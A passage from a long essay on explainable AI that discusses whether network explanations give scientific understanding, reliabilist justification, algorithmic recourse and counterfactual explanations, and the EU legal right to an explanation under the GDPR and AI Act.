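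One reply is that researchers can build the known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation must describe them. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but the knowledge of the causes then comes from the researchers. This approach also fixes only the main parts of the model and how they connect, not how the network works within each part.

Another objection is that the argument applies equally to ordinary theories, because a rival with a different mechanism could match any theory's predictions. Scientists still conclude that some theories describe real mechanisms, often because those theories succeed with many unrelated phenomena. Beisbart has no objection in principle to reasoning about networks in this way, but he thinks most networks apply to too narrow a range of cases. Oh and Jin could correctly reply that this reasoning goes beyond reliability and faithfulness. But then their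 conclusion depends partly on what they count as outside those two checks, and it does not put networks in a worse position than other models that have passed only those checks.

A faithful explanation of a reliable model can still offer a more limited gain. It can suggest candidate hypotheses and add to someone's objectual understanding of the phenomenon by showing which things go together. Both depend on support from outside the model. A feature is a serious candidate only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested. Without that support, the explanation describes only the model and not the phenomenon.

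### Which conditions a network can meet

Beisbart comes to a similar result from the theory of understanding. He imagines a scientist who has trained a network without putting much knowledge of the subject into it, and who uses it to predict a thunderstorm. Such networks exist. In 2021, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 of them to forecast the weather across the globe, using almost no meteorology, and together they did only slightly worse than one of the best conventional models. Later networks have done better than conventional models. To find out whether the scientist understands why there will be a thunderstorm, Beisbart collects five conditions that most accounts of explanatory understanding share or could accept:

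| Condition | What it requires | The scientist with the weather network |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An argument that leads to the thunderstorm and contains a law, a cause or something similar | Cannot tell whether the network contains one |
| Correctness | The explanation is true, or at least fits the observations | Has evidence only that the predictions are correct |
| Acceptance | The scientist accepts the explanation | Can accept only that there is one somewhere in the network |
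| Ability | The scientist can use it to work out what would happen in other conditions | Can run the network again, but has no explanation to reason from |
| Justification | The scientist has good reasons to accept it | Would need reasons to think that the network uses the variables that matter |

Most of the difficulty comes from the first condition. We can turn the network's prediction into an argument: the temperature and pressure have certain values now, the weather develops according to the network's function, and so there will be a thunderstorm. But the second premise is only the claim that the network is right. The premises of a conventional simulation include the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and also explain many other things.

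This limits what Erasmus and colleagues' deduction from the weights can do for science. The deduction explains why the network output "thunderstorm", but someone could follow every step without learning anything about why storms form.

Networks sometimes contain an explanation of the world. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the movements of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

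Scientists can learn more by running a model many times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a random forest on monthly temperatures and on the factors that change how much heat the atmosphere gains or loses. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included the factors due to human activity. This suggests that human activity partly caused the warming, provided that changing this input does not also change some other cause. Researchers must already know a lot about the climate to be sure that it doesn't, but they don't need to know how the model works inside, which partly supports Sullivan's view.

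### From an explanation to an experiment

Biologists trained a model called ProteinTalks on measurements of how the proteins in cells respond when researchers disturb the cells, then used SHAP to see which proteins mattered most to its predictions. This pointed to the enzyme AKR1C3 as a possible cause of drug resistance, according to *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*. The biologists tested this with siRNA, short pieces of RNA that stop cells from making most of a chosen protein, and the results supported the enzyme's proposed role.

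The SHAP scores were useful because they picked out one protein to test, but they were not themselves evidence of a mechanism. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that such scores need not even show whether more of a protein would raise or lower the model's output. The experiment changed the cells, so it supplied information about the phenomenon that reliability and faithfulness do not provide. It did not show that the model's calculation resembles what happens in a cell, but the biologists did not need it to show that.

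An explanation can also lead to a test that does not establish the underlying mechanism. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades, a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments in the blood. The company then built a simple classifier based on fragment length and tested it on a separate group of patients, where it generalised better than the kinds of marker that earlier researchers had reported. This is strong evidence that fragment length predicts the disease, but the test measures reliability. In Oh and Jin's example, a model that detected a patient's position would pass it too. To learn whether and how the disease changes the fragments, researchers would have to study the disease itself.

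Many explanations fail before anyone tests them in the laboratory. Researchers had hoped that the attention weights of single-cell models would show which genes control others, but *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found that the weights reflect which genes tend to be active together and carry no distinctive information about control.

For XAI in science, this favours keeping true explanations among the goals, as Erasmus and colleagues do. Páez accepts a surrogate that uses different features from the original model if it serves its users. In the ProteinTalks study, such a surrogate could have led the biologists to the wrong protein even if it predicted the model's outputs well. Páez is right that people can gain some understanding of a phenomenon before they have an explanation of it, because a list of connected proteins is worth having. But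 the biologists wanted to know what makes cells resistant, which requires a correct explanation of the cells. A faithful explanation of the model helps them reach one, but XAI cannot provide everything else they need.

Oh and Jin's discussion shows where the rest can come in:

- in the data, if researchers collect X-rays of sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals;
- in the design of the model, if they already know part of the mechanism, as Lemos and colleagues did;
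- in the interpretation, if they treat a feature as a cause only where independent theory says that it could be one;
- in an experiment on the phenomenon, such as the one on AKR1C3.

Scientists may want to use a result before they fully understand it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* proposes that they record such results as verified but not yet understood, and prioritize explaining them. Its examples include lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works. A treatment suggested by a network could be recorded this way after successful clinical trials, but an untested feature that SHAP ranked highly could not.

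## Whether reliability is enough, and what people affected by a decision are owed

Some philosophers think people can rely on opaque models just as doctors rely on lithium without fully understanding how it works. In their view, people need a good reason to rely on a model, but they can have one without an explanation or understanding of it.

### Interpretability as a means to something else

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that words such as "interpretable" and "understandable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical feature, such as a small number of weights, makes a model interpretable. Krishnan also argues that people who complain of a black box often want something further, such as a justification for acting on an output or an assurance that the system does not discriminate. Researchers who treat interpretability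 as the problem itself, she objects, overlook other ways to reach these ends.

Suppose the lender worries that its model turns down good borrowers. It could lend to a random sample of the people the model refuses and see who repays. If applicants with gaps above 4 repaid as well as other borrowers, it could add their loans to the training data and retrain the model without finding out about h2. An auditor could look for discrimination by comparing approval rates among equally good borrowers from different groups.

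Krishnan's second argument is better. Speith and colleagues' list of abilities weakens the first by giving "understanding" a meaning that researchers can test. But auditors can only find what they think of checking, and interpreting a model sometimes suggests what to check, as when LIME showed that a classifier was using the snow in the background to identify wolves. Krishnan is also writing about how to use an algorithm responsibly, and April doesn't use the hiring system that ranked her last. Even if an audit of 10,000 rankings showed that the system is fair overall, she might learn nothing from it about her own ranking.

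### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilists in epistemology hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing that it is there, because eyesight usually gets such things right, and she doesn't need a theory of the retina. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. According to their computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing the results of a simulation if the process that produced them is reliable. Four kinds of indicator show whether it is:

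- verification and validation, which mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which means finding out whether a result survives when modellers change their assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, which lets people who know the subject judge the model and its results.

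Verification is harder to apply to machine learning. The designers of a conventional weather simulation write down the equations it should solve, so they can check whether it solves them. Nobody writes down the function that a neural network should learn. Its developers can verify the code that trains it, but they have to rely mostly on the other indicators to judge whether the network is reliable.

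*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends Durán's theory from simulations to algorithms in general. Its indicators now include any method, metric, practice or knowledge of the subject that makes an algorithm more reliable. Durán prefers the propensity view of reliability, on which a reliable process is one that *would* usually give good results across an appropriate range of cases. On the frequency view, associated with Alvin Goldman, a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it has produced are true.

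*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds complementarity to the indicators, meaning that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. It also describes the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn them. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* applies the theory to the people responsible for a system. Because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences, they must justify believing or disbelieving the results instead of simply assuming that they are correct.

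### What a good record leaves out

The loan model could have an excellent record. In the earlier example, it approves 52 of the 100 applicants. If 50 of those 52 repay, the model was right about 96% of the people it approved. But the lender never finds out whether the 48 people it refused would have repaid. If the lender opened a branch where half the applicants had gaps above 4, all of them good borrowers, the model would wrongly refuse 50 of every 100 applicants, and its record could still be 96%.

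Durán and Formanek could reply that past success is only one indicator of reliability. Someone testing for robustness might raise an applicant's gap from 4 to 5 and notice the refusal, and an experienced loan officer would object to it at once. This is a good reply to anyone who equates reliability with past accuracy. But the officer can object only if he knows that the model refuses people like Ben, so he needs some functional understanding of the model for his expertise to be a check on it.

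The propensity view also requires more evidence than the frequency view. To say how a model would do in new cases, people need a reason to think that whatever made it succeed so far will continue to work. Tests on a wide range of cases can provide that reason, as can knowledge of the features and mechanisms the model uses. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy from its robustness, and argues that knowledge based on a model's output requires both.

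Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the patients it learned from, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. This seems a sensible way to limit the demand for understanding. A hospital that can test a model thoroughly on its own patients has less need to look inside it than one that cannot.

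Paul Humphreys raises a further problem about serious errors that are too rare to matter statistically. Suppose the police use a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right person but once makes an egregious mistake. Humphreys thinks this one error can be grounds for no longer calling the program reliable. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection, and he has a point, because one error in many thousands hardly changes the probability that the next identification is correct. But someone the police wrongly arrested wants to know why they arrested him, and the error rate does not explain that.

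Reliability also doesn't settle who has to answer him. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* compares algorithms with scientific instruments and with human witnesses, and finds that neither comparison quite works. Scientists mostly understand how their instruments calculate a reading, and people can hold a witness accountable for what she says, but neither is true of a machine-learning model. Reliabilists can instead hold the people who run the system responsible. "It is right 96% of the time" is a good answer when someone asks why a company chose the system, but it does not tell April why the company rejected her.

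John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, whose reasoning is also partly hidden. A manager who rejected April might not know his real reasons, or might make up more acceptable ones. The comparison is a good reason not to demand a complete account of a model's workings, but it doesn't show that April should get no reasons, since an employment tribunal would expect the manager to give some.

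### Reasons, recourse and understanding

A model's reliability is a reason to accept its decisions, but not a conclusive one, so a person can challenge a decision by showing that a generally reliable model got her case wrong. To do that, she needs to know something about how it reached the decision. A company could give her a list of reasons for the decision, advice she can act on, or an understanding of it.

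Many lenders give a list of the main reasons for a refusal, often based on SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) shows that such lists can direct people to features that will not help them, and proposes ranking features by how often a change to them would succeed. In the loan example, suppose that applicants can raise their income to at most 10 and lower their debt to 0, in whole steps:

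| Applicant | Higher incomes that would win approval | Lower debts that would win approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (income 4, debt 3) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Ben (income 9, debt 4) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 |

Relative to the reference applicant from the first section, SHAP gives Ana's income and debt −1 each, which suggests that she could work on either. But any reduction in her debt would get her the loan, while half of the possible increases in income would take her past the upper limit. Ben cannot get a loan by earning more or owing less. Listing his income as the reason would be accurate but would probably lead him to try to earn more.

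Recourse is the ability to reverse a decision by changing one's own circumstances. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue in *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* that people need it to make long-term plans and to trust the institutions that decide about them. The idea owes much to Wachter and colleagues, who want explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand". They intend counterfactual explanations to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a better result. A loan applicant who learns that he needed an income of £45,000 can contest the refusal if he earns £46,000 and the lender recorded the wrong figure.

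To find a counterfactual x′ for a person with features x, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that makes this sum small:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case and y′ is the output the person wants, so the first part measures how far the altered case falls short. The number λ sets how much this counts, and they raise it until the output is close enough to y′. The second part is the distance between the altered case and the real one:

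d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies among people, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Suppose the MAD is 2 for income and 1 for debt, both in units of £10,000. Ben needs a gap of 4, which he can reach with either an income lower by 1 or a debt higher by 1. The lower income is at a distance of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the higher debt at a distance of 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the method selects the explanation that he would have got the loan with £10,000 less income. If incomes varied less than debts, it would select the explanation that he would have got the loan with £10,000 more debt. Both statements are true, and which one he receives depends on how the lender measures distance.

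In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that the trend towards explanations people can act on has ethical drawbacks, because companies can select explanations that suit their own interests. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. A lender with hundreds of true counterfactuals to choose from could report only those that make its model look reasonable. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding, which they consider ethically preferable.

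Their objection is strongest when someone suspects discrimination, because sound advice about debt can conceal it. However, lenders could be just as selective when helping people understand a model, explaining its respectable parts and leaving out the rest. Aiming at understanding does not prevent this unless lenders must also state the main factors truthfully. Some applicants also just want the loan, and would rather have two sentences of advice than a lesson on the model.

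Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien suggest in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse means recommending something to a person rather than explaining a decision. This removes much of the conflict, because a lender can give both, and people can judge the explanation by whether it is true of the decision and the recommendation by whether it works when followed. It is harder to guarantee that a recommendation will work. As *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) points out, a model may change before the person applies again, and others who follow similar advice may compete for the same loans. If Ana saves for two years to widen her gap, the lender may have retrained its model by the time she is ready.

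Whether April understands an explanation depends partly on her, so nobody can owe her understanding in the way they can owe her a letter. Doctors face the same difficulty when they ask for consent to an operation. They have to explain it in a way the patient can follow and check that she has understood, but they cannot guarantee that she will. A company could likewise test how well people like its applicants understand its explanations, since users' own ratings are a poor guide to this. It would then owe April a true explanation that people in her position can usually follow.

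Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) that in most cases people have no moral right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. People in the European Union now have a legal right to one, though.

### What the European Court of Justice requires

In 2018, Mittelstadt and colleagues observed that machine-learning researchers used "explanation" in a sense far from its meaning in law. In 2025, in a case much like Ben's, judges decided what counts as an explanation of an automated decision.

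An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people subject to certain automated decisions may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK asked, and Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. But the score it gave her showed very good credit standing, although the refusal had been based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

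A court in Vienna asked an expert what information the company owed her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. The court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision came about.

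The ruling requires the explanation to be true, concise and intelligible. A company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If the assessment that led to CK being refused differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to her, the company has to explain the difference. The judges said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, and that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

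These requirements follow from the purpose the judges gave the right, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. People cannot do that without understanding the reasons for the decision. So the law treats understanding as the point of an explanation, much as Páez does, but requires a truthful explanation as the means, as Erasmus and colleagues would. The judges assess what the company provides and do not ask it to show that the person has understood.

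A complete weight-by-weight trace would fail if it were all that a company provided. The trace of a decision by the mammogram classifier is true, but nobody could call 1.8 billion multiplications concise. The derivation of Ben's refusal, with four short premises, might pass. These are the likely results for several accounts that a lender might give:

| What the lender provides | True? | Intelligible? | Likely to satisfy the Court? |
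|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight and step of a large network | Yes | No | No |
| "We approve anyone with a gap of at least 2" | Not for Ben | Yes | No |
| "With £10,000 more debt, you would have got the loan" | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| "We use only your income and debt, and approve gaps from 2 to 4" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is uncertain because the judges said that the Vienna court could accept information about how far a change in CK's data would have altered the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues propose. But they also said that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. A single counterfactual about debt would not tell an applicant that the model also used her postcode. For the same reason, a surrogate based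 on income would not adequately explain a model that decides by postcode, however well it predicts the results.

The ruling does not require an explanation to describe a model's internal steps. Since information about what would have changed the result can be enough, a correct account of how decisions depend on a person's data should be enough too, even if it leaves out h1 and h2. This partly agrees with Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions*, which argues that XAI researchers are broadly right to put interpretability before completeness, and accepts explanations that are not faithful to how a network computes its predictions. The ruling leaves room for such explanations only if they are right about which data the company used and how the data affected the result.

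A complete trace could still be useful as evidence, because an expert working for a court could use the weights to check whether the company's short explanation is true. The judges did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to check the explanation herself. But if a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

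### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but someone in human resources may have made the final decision in April's case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring but not those for detecting financial fraud. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

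Article 86 is about the decision, not the model, so April could ask how much the ranking counted and what else the department considered. "Clear" suggests that the explanation has to be intelligible. The article does not mention truth, but an account that gave the wrong reasons would not explain the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" also applies to Article 86. It calls for explanations that help people recognise violations of their rights, and quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that a person with a right against discrimination "needs to see what factors are used". A trace of the weights alone would not help people recognise such violations, and it would leave out what the people in the department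 did.

It is less clear when the right takes effect. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For credit scoring and recruitment, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies and the right already exists on paper. But the rule classifying these systems as high-risk was also postponed, so a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027.

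Under the amendment, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer that introduced its ranking system in 2026 and did not change its design might never owe April an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and an analysis from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited.

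If the lender's model refuses Ben without human involvement, he can ask for an explanation under the GDPR now, without waiting for any of these dates. That law may change too. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.
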